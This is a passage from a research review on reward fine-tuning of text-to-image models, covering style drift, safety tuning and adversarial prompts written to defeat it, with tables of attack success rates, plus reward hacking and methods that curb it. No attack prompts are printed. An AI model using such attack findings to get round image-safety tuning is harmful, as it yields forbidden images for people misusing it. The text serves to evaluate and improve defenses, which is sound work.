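Guo and colleagues accept that people have an average taste in a statistical sense, and that an image generator may reasonably follow it by default. They object when a model follows it against an explicit instruction. They regard image generators as tools that extend what the user can do, so in their view a model that brightens a picture the user wanted bleak replaces the user's judgement with someone else's. They suspect that this other judgement partly serves developers, who want to protect their reputations and limit their legal risks.

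Guo and colleagues also worry that users who keep receiving polished versions of what they asked for may start to ask for polished pictures. They call this "reversed alignment". A related concern is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", in which a simple score, such as a count of steps or likes, replaces the richer value it was meant to represent. Guo and colleagues think beauty is especially vulnerable to this because people disagree about it so much.

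The main objection is that most people would regard these qualities as defects, and that pleasing the majority is practical for a product with many users. Guo and colleagues reply that only low clarity is arguably a technical flaw, and even blur can convey motion or mood. They also deny that the majority would lose anything if models followed such requests. Nano Banana's HPSv3 score dropped by 9.35 points on the unattractive prompts, far more than any other model's, while its ordinary images scored about 12.1, close to FLUX.1-dev.

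The reply seems right for explicit requests, since a default only needs to apply where the prompt leaves something open. The objection is stronger for vague prompts. Someone who asks for "a gloomy street" may want a handsome picture of a gloomy street, and no score can determine how gloomy the picture itself should be. Nano Banana shows that one system can do both things well, but Google hasn't published how it trained the model, so it isn't evidence that a developer could achieve this by changing the reward.

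Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference tuning to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, the official exhibition whose jury rejected painters such as Manet. Li argues that a better reward won't help, because new movements begin with work that a reward would score badly. Li also argues that people should supply the constraints themselves. Guo and colleagues' results fit the claim that rewards score such work badly. The claim that a better reward won't help is less convincing, because the GenEval reward changed the model's response to unattractive prompts very little.

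### Changes of style that nobody requested

Reward fine-tuning can also change the style of pictures when the prompt doesn't mention style. The best-known case is the DDPO model that drew cartoons when prompted for animals doing human activities. In a later article, Black and colleagues say they did not intend this change and attribute it to the base model's training pictures.

Their aesthetic reward instead pushed the model towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings. According to a footnote in the article, the aesthetic scorer had been faulty, apparently because of a problem with number formats and the image encoder. The image model still adapted to the faulty scorer, so the drawings may reflect a software error as much as anyone's taste.

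Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, reproduced the drift to cartoons with a different reward, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. They used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the animal activities and two other sets of prompts. In their samples, every DDPO image of an animal activity was a cartoon. Backgrounds tended to become a single colour on prompts about coloured fruit and vegetables or the positions of objects. This reward didn't use LLaVA, so LLaVA's ability to recognise cartoons can't fully explain the drift.

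Hu and colleagues think the cause is that DDPO gives every denoising step the same reward. If a cartoon happens to match the prompt better than a photograph, the steps that chose the cartoon style get as much credit as the steps that drew the bear correctly. Their method, B²-DiffuRL, tries to separate the two:

1. The model denoises an image part of the way, which settles its rough layout and style.
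2. From that point it continues three times with different random noise, producing three finished images.
3. Training uses only the best and the worst of the three, provided that one scored above average for the prompt and the other below.
4. At first, training covers only the last 14 of the 20 denoising steps. It gradually extends to the earlier ones.

Because the two images share a style, the difference in their rewards can't teach the model to favour that style. Splitting the images late protects the style but gives the model little to learn from. When they split with only two steps left, just 8% of the groups contained both a good and a bad match to the prompt, compared with 43% at 14 steps and 66% when they split at the start. The protection must weaken as training extends to the earliest steps, since the images then share only their starting noise.

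The results below compare the two methods by inception score, which is higher for more varied sets of images, and by CLIPScore on new prompts built from the same templates.

| Measure and model | Animal activities | Coloured fruit and vegetables | Positions of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception score, base model | 1.318 | 1.413 | 1.358 |
| Inception score, DDPO | 1.289 | 1.332 | 1.327 |
| Inception score, B²-DiffuRL | 1.313 | 1.358 | 1.335 |
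| CLIPScore, base model | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.298 |
| CLIPScore, DDPO | 0.370 | 0.318 | 0.313 |
| CLIPScore, B²-DiffuRL | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.318 |

B²-DiffuRL avoided about four fifths of DDPO's loss of variety on the animal prompts, but only about a third and a quarter on the other two sets. It also matched the new prompts better, so keeping the original styles didn't make it follow prompts less closely. However, the inception score depends on an object classifier and doesn't measure style directly, so the evidence that the cartoons went away comes from the sample images.

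Style can also drift late in training. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which introduces a competing method to Flow-GRPO, reports that Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 epochs before grid-like noise and random style changes appeared.

The same work shows how much the wording of a reward matters when a vision-language model scores the images. Asking the model whether an image had professional quality often led to styles that didn't look like photographs, while asking whether the image looked photorealistic produced mostly realistic lighting and a consistent look.

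### Named artistic styles

A prompt can also name the style it wants. In *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025) used UniGenBench++, which scores style separately, to compare FLUX.1-dev with four versions trained for human preference. None of the four used a KL penalty. The team's own method, G²RPO, adds randomness at only one denoising step at a time, so differences in reward within a group must come from that step. The full version also finishes each image several times, with a different number of steps each time, and adds up the resulting advantages.

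| Model | Overall | Style | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base) | 61.6 | 84.6 | 71.1 |
| DanceGRPO | 66.1 | 76.0 | 80.8 |
| MixGRPO | 66.6 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| G²RPO, one number of steps | 66.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| G²RPO, full version | 69.2 | 76.2 | 79.3 |

The overall score rose for all four versions, which hid a drop of 4 to 11 points in style. Grammar was the only other of the ten abilities to fall in all four, by at most two points.

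Zhou and colleagues say that the simpler version of G²RPO overfits to the reward models' biases and produces a narrower range of images, which hurts both style and layout. The style scores support this, but the layout scores were higher than the base model's in every case and were low only compared with those of DanceGRPO and MixGRPO. The full version recovered only 2.5 of the 10.9 points that the simpler one lost on style.

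People judged named styles in a study by Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. Their method, SRPO, scores the same image twice, once with a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and uses the difference as the reward:

$$r(x)=f_{\mathrm{img}}(x)^{T}\,(C_1-C_2)$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{img}}(x)$ is the reward model's numerical description of the image, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are its descriptions of the two prompts. A bias that raises both scores equally cancels out. Shen and colleagues mention that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple and ImageReward to overexposed areas.

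Shen and colleagues put a style word in front of 200 simple photo prompts and generated images before and after training with such words. Annotators chose the image that was closer to the style, and used general attractiveness to break ties. Training helped with some styles, but for "Cyberpunk" most results were about the same as the base model's, and the images had grid-like flaws. They found that training worked best for words common in the reward model's training data, such as "painting", which suggests that a reward model can't teach a style it barely recognises. Because these models were trained towards the styles, the study doesn't test whether an ordinary preference-tuned model still follows a request for one.

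Photorealism is also a style, and two methods that trained FLUX.1-dev with the same reward model, HPSv2.1, had opposite effects on it. In an evaluation with 500 prompts, annotators rated 8.2% of the original model's images excellent for realism. DanceGRPO lowered this to 5.3%, while SRPO, which used the reward model to aim for realism and fine texture, raised it to 38.9%.

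## Unsafe and adversarial prompts

Some developers want an image model to ignore the unsafe part of a request. If someone asks for a man lying in a pool of blood, they want it to draw the man without the blood. Reward fine-tuning can train a model to do this, but the training may fail when people write prompts to defeat it. Tuning a model only for beauty or faithfulness to the prompt could also make unsafe images more or less common as a side effect.

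### Training a model to ignore unsafe requests

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained an image model on preference pairs. A language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part. The image model generated an image from each version, which gave a safe and an unsafe image of nearly the same scene. DPO then trained the model to prefer the safe image for both prompts. The safe prompts were included so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore prompts in general.

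The share of unsafe images after training depended heavily on the choice of preferred picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe images for 51% of the test prompts before training and 7% afterwards. The figure after training was 21% when the preferred picture was plain black, and 16% when it was the unsafe picture with a warning sign placed over it.

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) let the preferred picture depend on the user. They invented 1,000 users with details such as age, religion and health, and used GPT-4.1-mini to infer which subjects each user would want to avoid. The safe picture is preferred when the user avoids the subject, and the unsafe one when the user accepts it. A small add-on gives the image model the user's profile. Inferring someone's limits from their religion or health invites stereotyping, and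 the team recommends that real systems let users set their own limits.

A safety reward can replace the pairs. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO on its own current images. Their reward uses HPSv2, which turns an image and a text into lists of numbers, $z_I$ and $z_T$, and scores how well they match. They averaged the numbers for some safe descriptions and for some unsafe ones, and took the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one, $v$. If a prompt lies on the unsafe side, the reward compares the image with a shifted version of the prompt:

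$$r=z_I\cdot\frac{z_T+\alpha v}{\lVert z_T+\alpha v\rVert}$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A harmless prompt gets no shift, so its reward is the ordinary match. For an unsafe prompt, the shift makes the reward highest when the model draws something close to the request but safer.

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) trained a small controller and left the image model unchanged. Every few denoising steps, the controller checks the unfinished image and weakens whatever is pushing it towards unsafe content. Its reward combines safety, beauty and faithfulness to the prompt.

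### Plain unsafe prompts

All four teams tested on all or part of I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The table gives the share of images that automatic detectors classified as unsafe. The teams used somewhat different detectors, so the fairest comparison is between the two figures within the same row.

| Method | Base model | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
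|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard, its developers' test | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% | 11% |
| AlignGuard, retest by Lei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 33% |
| Personalised tuning, strictest profile | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38% | 12% |
| AlignGuard, its developers' test | Stable Diffusion XL | 31% | 8% |
| AlignGuard, retest by Lei and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | 31% | 30% |
| Personalised tuning, strictest profile | Stable Diffusion XL | 31% | 5% |
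| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 18% |
| Controller by Han and Lee | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% | 21% |

The results of the two AlignGuard tests are hard to reconcile. The base models scored almost the same in both, so the prompts and detectors probably don't explain the gap. Lei and colleagues tested the method under its earlier name, SafetyDPO, and may have used a different version of the trained weights or other settings. They were also comparing it with their own method. Until someone explains the gap, the developers' figures are best treated as what AlignGuard can achieve under good conditions.

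The personalised model also gave an odd result on Lei and colleagues' own test prompts, where even the most permissive profile cut the rate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 51% to 26%. Images made with that profile also scored higher than the base model's for human preference and beauty. The team explains that a permissive profile relaxes excessive restrictions, but the base model had none to relax. My best guess is that the training images themselves caused the result, by changing the model's output whatever the profile.

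Kumar and colleagues' two best results come from different versions of their model. The version in the table cut the number of nude body parts detected across I2P from 646 to 31. A second version, whose reward used only unsafe descriptions, cut it to 15 but still produced unsafe images of some kind for 33% of the prompts. The difference between 31 and 15 means little, because the detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits, which make up 27 of the 31 and 12 of the 15.

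Safety tuning also partly carries over to harms outside the training prompts. SafeDiffusion-R1 trained mainly on prompts about nudity, yet the share of unsafe images fell from 46% to 17% on prompts about violence and from 48% to 16% on prompts about self-harm. Lei and colleagues' model, however, did clearly worse on new harmful concepts than on those it had trained on. It produced unsafe images for 35% of prompts about new concepts, compared with 12% for trained ones. The base model's rate on the new concepts was 86%.

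### Prompts written to defeat the tuning

Most attacks on image models search for wording that looks harmless, or even meaningless, but still produces a forbidden image. AlignGuard reports that four such attacks produced unsafe images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 43% to 67% of cases, and from its own tuned model in 7% to 12%. The reduction was almost as large as on plain prompts from the same collection.

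A later test by Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, was much less favourable. They ran AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured an average attack success rate of 36.5%. The tuning still helped, lowering the success rate of one attack from 21.8% to 8.9%. This test doesn't directly contradict the first, because it used a newer base model and covered only nudity.

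AlignGuard, the only preference-trained method in that study, appears only in this side comparison. The main comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, covers methods that guide sampling, edit the denoising network's weights or retrain the text encoder. None of them trains the image model with a reward or preference pairs. Each average below covers four attacks and one set of plain sexual prompts.

| Method | What it changes | Average success rate | Highest of the five |
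|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| SLD | Sampling | 59.8% | 98.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 38.1% | 65.4% |
| SaFeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 35.1% | 73.8% |
| RECE | Denoising network | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| MACE | Denoising network | 7.4% | 10.3% |
| STEREO | Denoising network | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.4% | 1.1% |

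The base model's rate on the plain prompts was 34.3%. SLD lowered this to 20.8% but gave no protection against the strongest attack, so results on plain prompts can be a poor predictor of resistance to attacks.

SAGE is Yousaf and colleagues' own method. Its 1.2% rate is impressive but covers only nudity on one old model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE's average was 12.2%, and the strongest attack succeeded in 30.8% of cases. DES and AdvUnlearn also had slightly lower rates than SAGE in the main comparison. The argument for SAGE is that it does less damage to ordinary images.

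### The cost to harmless prompts

Developers of safety methods usually check for damage with CLIPScore and with FID, which measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. Neither measures whether an image contains the right number of objects. Yousaf and colleagues therefore added TIFA, a benchmark in which a vision-language model answers 25,829 questions about images generated from 4,081 prompts. They also ran four of GenEval's six tasks, leaving out two on which the base model did very badly.

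| Method | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.9 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.9 |
| DES | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| MACE | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 |
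| SaFeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 |

DES shows the problem best. Its FID is better than the base model's and its CLIPScore is only a point lower, but its TIFA score is almost five points lower overall and 13 lower on questions about food. Its CLIPScore for food was about the same as for subjects where TIFA fell much less.

CLIPScore ranks the ten models in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie, so the claim that the usual scores miss the damage is somewhat too strong. But the differences in CLIPScore are so small that they look negligible, and the score doesn't reveal losses confined to one kind of subject.

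Some of the apparent safety may also come from this damage. MACE included both requested objects in only 9% of images, compared with 35% for the base model. But damage doesn't guarantee safety, since Safe-CLIP had the lowest TIFA score and more than a third of the attacks on it still succeeded.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the losses to the text encoder. Safety training pulls the encodings of harmless prompts closer together, so the image model distinguishes them less well. DES reduced their spread to 80% of the original and AdvUnlearn to about 71%. SAGE adds two terms to the training of DES, one that penalises this contraction and one that keeps the encodings of similar prompts similar. With SAGE, the spread stayed at 96% of the original and TIFA rose from 71.6 to 75.4, while the average attack success rate rose by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence for the explanation, but only for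 methods that retrain the text encoder.

Tuning by preference or reward can also make a model follow prompts less accurately or produce lower-quality images. AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9, with the largest loss on activities. SafeDiffusion-R1 raised the GenEval score from 42% to 48%, but its training included more than 7,000 prompts similar to GenEval's. Training on nudity prompts alone raised the score to 44%, a gain about as large as the usual variation between random seeds. SafeDiffusion-R1 also worsened FID from 37 to 52, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated images.

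The design of the safety reward can make these side effects far worse. When Kumar and colleagues simply penalised images for matching unsafe prompts, the unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.02, but FID rose from 91 to 167. Their shifted reward lowered the unsafe score to 0.002, with an FID of 99.

### Why a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound

An attacker needs one prompt that works and can choose it after seeing how the model behaves. If $p(a)$ is the chance that attack prompt $a$ succeeds, then

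$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{tested}}p(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\,\in\,\text{all}}p(a)$$

Testing more prompts can only raise the highest success rate found. The average success rate is lower because it includes the failed attacks. Even when the average is low, repeated attempts can succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance, someone who made 100 attempts would get at least one forbidden image about 70% of the time.

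The bound assumes that the detector is right. One that counts armpits as nudity can push the measured rate above the true one.

The attacks in a fixed set can also be weak. In Han and Lee's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial prompts raised the base model's share of unsafe images from 41% to 49%. With the controller, the share was lower on adversarial prompts (17%) than on plain ones (21%), so these attacks hardly tested the defence.

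Han and Lee then tried attacks that alter the unfinished image, which requires access to the running model. When they ignored the controller's safety detector, the attack produced unsafe images in 28% of cases. The rate rose to 31% when they also tried to fool that detector, and to 35% when they targeted the whole control system. The same outside judge scored all three, so the increase came from the attacks.

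Yousaf and colleagues also tested SAGE against a stronger attack that uses a model's weights. The attack succeeded against the base model in 84.5% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the detector, and against SAGE in 1.3% to 2.3%. They describe a single set of 310 prompts for all the models and don't say whether they repeated the search against SAGE's own text encoder. If they didn't, the SAGE figure is also only a lower bound on the attack's success rate.

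### Training on the failures

Adversarial training, an obvious defense, alternates between searching for prompts that defeat the current model and training the model on them. Each round removes some weaknesses, so the next search has to find others. AdvUnlearn, which uses this method, had the lowest average attack success rate in the main comparison.

It also lost 13 points on TIFA, so the approach can make images match ordinary users' prompts less closely. Its protection is weaker against attacks that weren't used in training. The stronger attack used to test SAGE succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 2.6% to 6.8% of cases, still far below the base model's rate.

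Combining adversarial training with GRPO would bring further difficulties. Each search for attacks requires generating and judging many images, and old attacks become outdated because the model changes after each round. A single run of SafeDiffusion-R1 took about 72 GPU-hours without any search for attacks. The learning signal also weakens as the model improves. If an attack succeeds in one image out of 100 and the reward only separates safe from unsafe, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no unsafe image, and the model will learn nothing from them. A model trained against the same detector for many rounds may also learn to draw unsafe images that the detector misses.

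### Side effects of tuning for beauty or faithfulness

The main comparisons in these safety studies don't include both a public model tuned for beauty or faithfulness and its own base model, so they can't show whether such tuning changes how often a model produces unsafe images. Many general-purpose methods also weren't aimed at safety. A table in the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) lists DPOK and D3PO, a related preference method, as not specifically addressing it.

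Theory gives good reason to expect faithfulness rewards to increase the risk. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the training prompts include unsafe ones, a reward for matching the prompt favours unsafe images. The risk could rise even without unsafe training prompts. Bhatnagar measured a sixfold average rise in the odds of success. If that rise carried over fully to unsafe requests, a model that fulfilled 40% of them before training would fulfil 80% afterwards. Nobody has shown that the rise carries over, and gains on requests for positions and counts may have little bearing on requests for violence or nudity.

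Training on beauty rewards might make violent images rarer or milder, because these rewards are biased against gloomy scenes and frightened or angry faces. It might leave nudity unchanged or make it more polished, since nude images needn't be gloomy. Kumar and colleagues report that ImageReward's developers excluded sexual and other unsafe material from its training data. Its scores for such images therefore have little basis.

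An ablation of SafeDiffusion-R1 comes closest to measuring how an ordinary preference reward affects nudity. Without the shift towards safety, the average unsafe score on nudity prompts stayed above 0.6 throughout. This suggests that the reward doesn't remove nudity by itself, but it doesn't establish whether the reward made nudity more or less common. A direct test would run the same unsafe prompts, and harmless ones of similar difficulty, through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO versions.

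## Which training choices preserve the gains

Some fine-tuned models keep most of their gain on new prompts, while others end up worse than their base models. If training choices cause this difference, developers can act on it. The most useful experiments change one training choice and keep the base model and the amount of training the same. Few such experiments exist, and in nearly all of them the team had invented one of the methods it compared.

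### The training algorithm

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two established algorithms, GRPO and DPO, without proposing a new one. The study fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, on 5,600 training prompts from T2I-CompBench. GRPO generated four new images per prompt during training. For DPO, the base model generated four images per prompt in advance, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preferred and rejected images. With the same reward model, both algorithms took a similar amount of time, between two and four hours on eight GPUs.

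The team then tested the models on T2I-CompBench and on GenEval, whose short templates were not part of the training.

| Training reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
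| ORM | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on T2I-CompBench with all four rewards. Tong and colleagues report an average relative lead of 11.53%, which is an average difference of five points in the table's scores. On GenEval, GRPO scored higher with all four rewards, by an average of 1.25 points. That difference is within the usual variation between random seeds, though its consistency across rewards is some reassurance.

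The overall GenEval scores hide much larger differences between skills. These are averages over the four rewards:

| GenEval task | Base model | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Position | 76.3 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| Separate colours for two objects | 63.5 | 63.9 | 70.1 |

DPO made the model worse than its base at counting and positions but better at colours, while GRPO improved counting and positions and left colours about the same. DPO probably did worse on counting and positions because its preference pairs stayed fixed throughout training. When the team redrew the pairs from the current model after each round, using HPS as the reward, DPO's counting score rose from 48.1 to 57.8 over three extra rounds, which supports this explanation. But its overall GenEval score barely changed, because other skills got worse.

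GRPO's advantage on GenEval also disappeared with more training prompts. Tong and colleagues used GPT-4o to triple the number of prompts within the same categories. DPO's GenEval score then rose from 77.3 to 79.3, while GRPO's fell from 79.2 to 78.2, and the two still took about the same time. As GRPO's group size grew from 4 images to 16, its T2I-CompBench score kept rising, but its GenEval score peaked at 8 images. These changes are small, but they make it hard to claim that GRPO generalises better in all conditions.

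The choice of reward model mattered at least as much. Switching from HPS to UnifiedReward raised the GenEval score by 1.8 points with GRPO and 2.7 with DPO. When three reward models were used to pick the best of four images for GenEval prompts, UnifiedReward did best, followed by ImageReward and HPS. The models fine-tuned with them ranked in the same order, but three reward models are too few to establish a rule. Picking the best of four images gave GenEval scores of 82 to 84, higher than any fine-tuned model scored with a single image. This fits the view that fine-tuning mainly makes rare successes more frequent.

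Methods that pass gradients through the reward model are a third option. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) compared two of them, ReFL and DRaFT, with reward-weighted training, RAFT (which trains the model on its own highest-scoring images), and their own version of DDPO. All five methods fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on the same 1.5 million prompts from real users, with ImageReward as the reward. The team tested the resulting models on held-out prompts from the same collection and on PartiPrompts, a varied set of more than 1,600 difficult prompts. The retained shares can be calculated from the published ImageReward scores.

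| Method | User prompts, base → fine-tuned | PartiPrompts, base → fine-tuned | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 0.17 → 1.29 | 0.41 → 0.83 | 37% |
| DRaFT | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.41 → 0.63 | 34% |
| DDPO, large-scale version | 0.17 → 0.85 | 0.41 → 0.73 | 47% |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 78% |
| RAFT | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 54% |

DRaFT and DDPO are the fairest comparison because they reached almost the same score on familiar prompts, and DDPO kept more of its gain on PartiPrompts. Reward-weighted training kept the largest share of its gain, but that gain was so small that DDPO still did better on the new prompts. ReFL had the highest ImageReward score on both sets, yet people preferred DDPO's images on both. ReFL's images had too much detail and high-frequency noise, which Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They suspect that gradient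 methods are more prone to it because the gradient shows directly how to change an image to raise its score.

This contradicts the earlier test by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which the gradient method AlignProp kept a larger share of its gain than DDPO. That test's new prompts were much closer to the training prompts, which may explain the difference. Each team also ran its competitors' methods itself. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained every method except RAFT, whose training diverged, until its score levelled off, which took from 5.5 to 34 hours depending on the method.

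### Staying close to known images

The ordinary KL penalty and a penalty based on real pictures protect against different kinds of damage. If $q$ is the fine-tuned model's distribution of images and $p$ is the distribution it should stay close to, there are two ways to measure the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]\qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

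The ordinary penalty uses the first, which averages over images that the fine-tuned model generates, so it mainly penalizes the model for generating things that were rare before fine-tuning. The second averages over known images, so it mainly penalizes the model for no longer generating some of them. An invented example with only two kinds of image, photographs and sketches, shows how much the difference matters.

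| Change in the share of sketches | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| From 0.01% to 50% | 3.91 | 0.69 |

If sketches vanished completely, the first divergence would stay at 0.69 and the second would become infinite. The ordinary penalty is therefore better at preventing strange new images than at preserving variety.

The second kind needs examples of images worth keeping, and real pictures can provide them. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues added the base model's original training loss to the reward objective, so that training minimises

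$$-J(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the reward objective, $z_t$ is a real picture with noise $\epsilon$ added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Up to a constant and the weighting of the steps, this loss is an upper bound on the second divergence, with real pictures as $p$. Unlike the ordinary penalty, it still trains the model on sketches after the model has stopped drawing them.

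The penalty's protection depends on which pictures it uses. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues selected 12 million that an aesthetic predictor had scored above 6. These probably include few dim or blurred photographs, so the penalty would do little to preserve the model's ability to produce them. The comparison with ReFL and the other methods also doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the algorithm's.

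Clipping, which DDPO and GRPO both use, is a weaker restraint because it limits each update but not the total distance from the base model. Many small steps can still add up to a large drift. GRPO-Guard, which aims to limit over-optimisation, still did worse than its base model in Wang and Ying's test when each generated many images.

Another approach is to avoid updates that disturb the model for no benefit. *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the seven-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. Images generated for the same prompt often have nearly the same background. GRPO gives every token in an image the same advantage, so it makes a patch of sky more likely if the image succeeded and less likely if it failed, even when the patches look alike. These conflicting updates add noise to training. In long runs with the GenEval reward, the model gradually lost its ability to draw things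 such as bicycles.

STAGE compares each token with the tokens at the same position in images that received the opposite advantage. The more similar they are, the smaller the update and the stronger the KL penalty on that token. A second change deals with the model's uncertainty about the next token, called entropy, which can swing or collapse during training. STAGE gives the highest-scoring images in a group a bonus,

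$$R^{\mathrm{ent}}=\frac{1}{1+(H_{\mathrm{ref}}-H_\theta)^2}$$

where $H_\theta$ and $H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the average entropy of the image's tokens under the current model and under the reference model. The bonus is largest when the two are equal. It also separates correct images that would otherwise all earn the same reward.

The comparison with ordinary GRPO used the same base model and the GenEval reward, with these results on and off the training task:

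| Measure | Base model | GRPO | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| T2I-CompBench, number | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.528 |
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.636 | 0.714 | 0.746 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.349 | 0.403 | 0.439 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.493 | 0.609 | 0.644 |
| T2I-CompBench, 2D position | 0.193 | 0.276 | 0.305 |
| T2I-CompBench, 3D position | 0.328 | 0.369 | 0.367 |
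| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The two models count equally well on GenEval, but only STAGE's improvement carried over to T2I-CompBench. The model trained with ordinary GRPO gained 26 points on GenEval but was no better with numbers on T2I-CompBench than the base model. This is good evidence that details of the training can decide whether a skill carries over, and that you can't tell from the GenEval score whether it did. Repeated runs and human judges would make the evidence more convincing, since STAGE's inventors ran both versions and all the scores are automatic.

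Their ablations make the role of the KL penalty less clear. One version left out the entropy bonus and dropped the KL penalty for groups in which every image earned the same reward. It reached only 0.81 on GenEval, the training task, but transferred better than ordinary GRPO, scoring higher on all five T2I-CompBench measures in the ablation, including texture (0.656 against 0.609) and 2D position (0.307 against 0.276).

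Changing the reward raised scores more than switching from GRPO to STAGE did. With the GenEval reward, the average over all eight T2I-CompBench categories was 0.435 for GRPO and 0.465 for STAGE. STAGE added very little when training used a mixture of rewards for human preference, object detection and questions about the image, where the averages were 0.523 and 0.526. The mixed-reward runs followed T2I-R1's setup, so the training prompts may also have changed, and some of the higher score could come from prompts closer to T2I-CompBench's.

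### Narrow peaks in the reward

Developers can also change how the image model uses the reward, without building a better reward model or adding another reward for artifacts. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a pixel change that no person would notice can change the classifier's answer. Similarly, an image may score highly only because of a detail that the reward model overrates. Kim and Sim expect such a score to be a narrow peak, meaning that it falls sharply if the image changes slightly.

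Their method, RSA-FT, therefore scores an image by the worst version of it within a small distance $\rho$:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta,c)$$

Suppose one image scores 0.9 but drops to 0.4 after a small change, while another scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. Ordinary training favours the first image and RSA-FT favours the second. Searching for the worst version would take too long, so RSA-FT takes a single step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It does the same to the image model's weights:

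$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\lVert\nabla_x r\rVert}\qquad\qquad \epsilon_\theta=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\lVert\nabla_\theta r\rVert}$$

The update then maximises the score with both changes applied, $r\big(x_0(\theta+\epsilon_\theta)+\delta,\,c\big)$. Changing the image keeps the model from relying on an exact pattern of pixels, and changing the weights keeps it from relying on exact weight values. Kim and Sim report that each change helps on its own and that using both works best.

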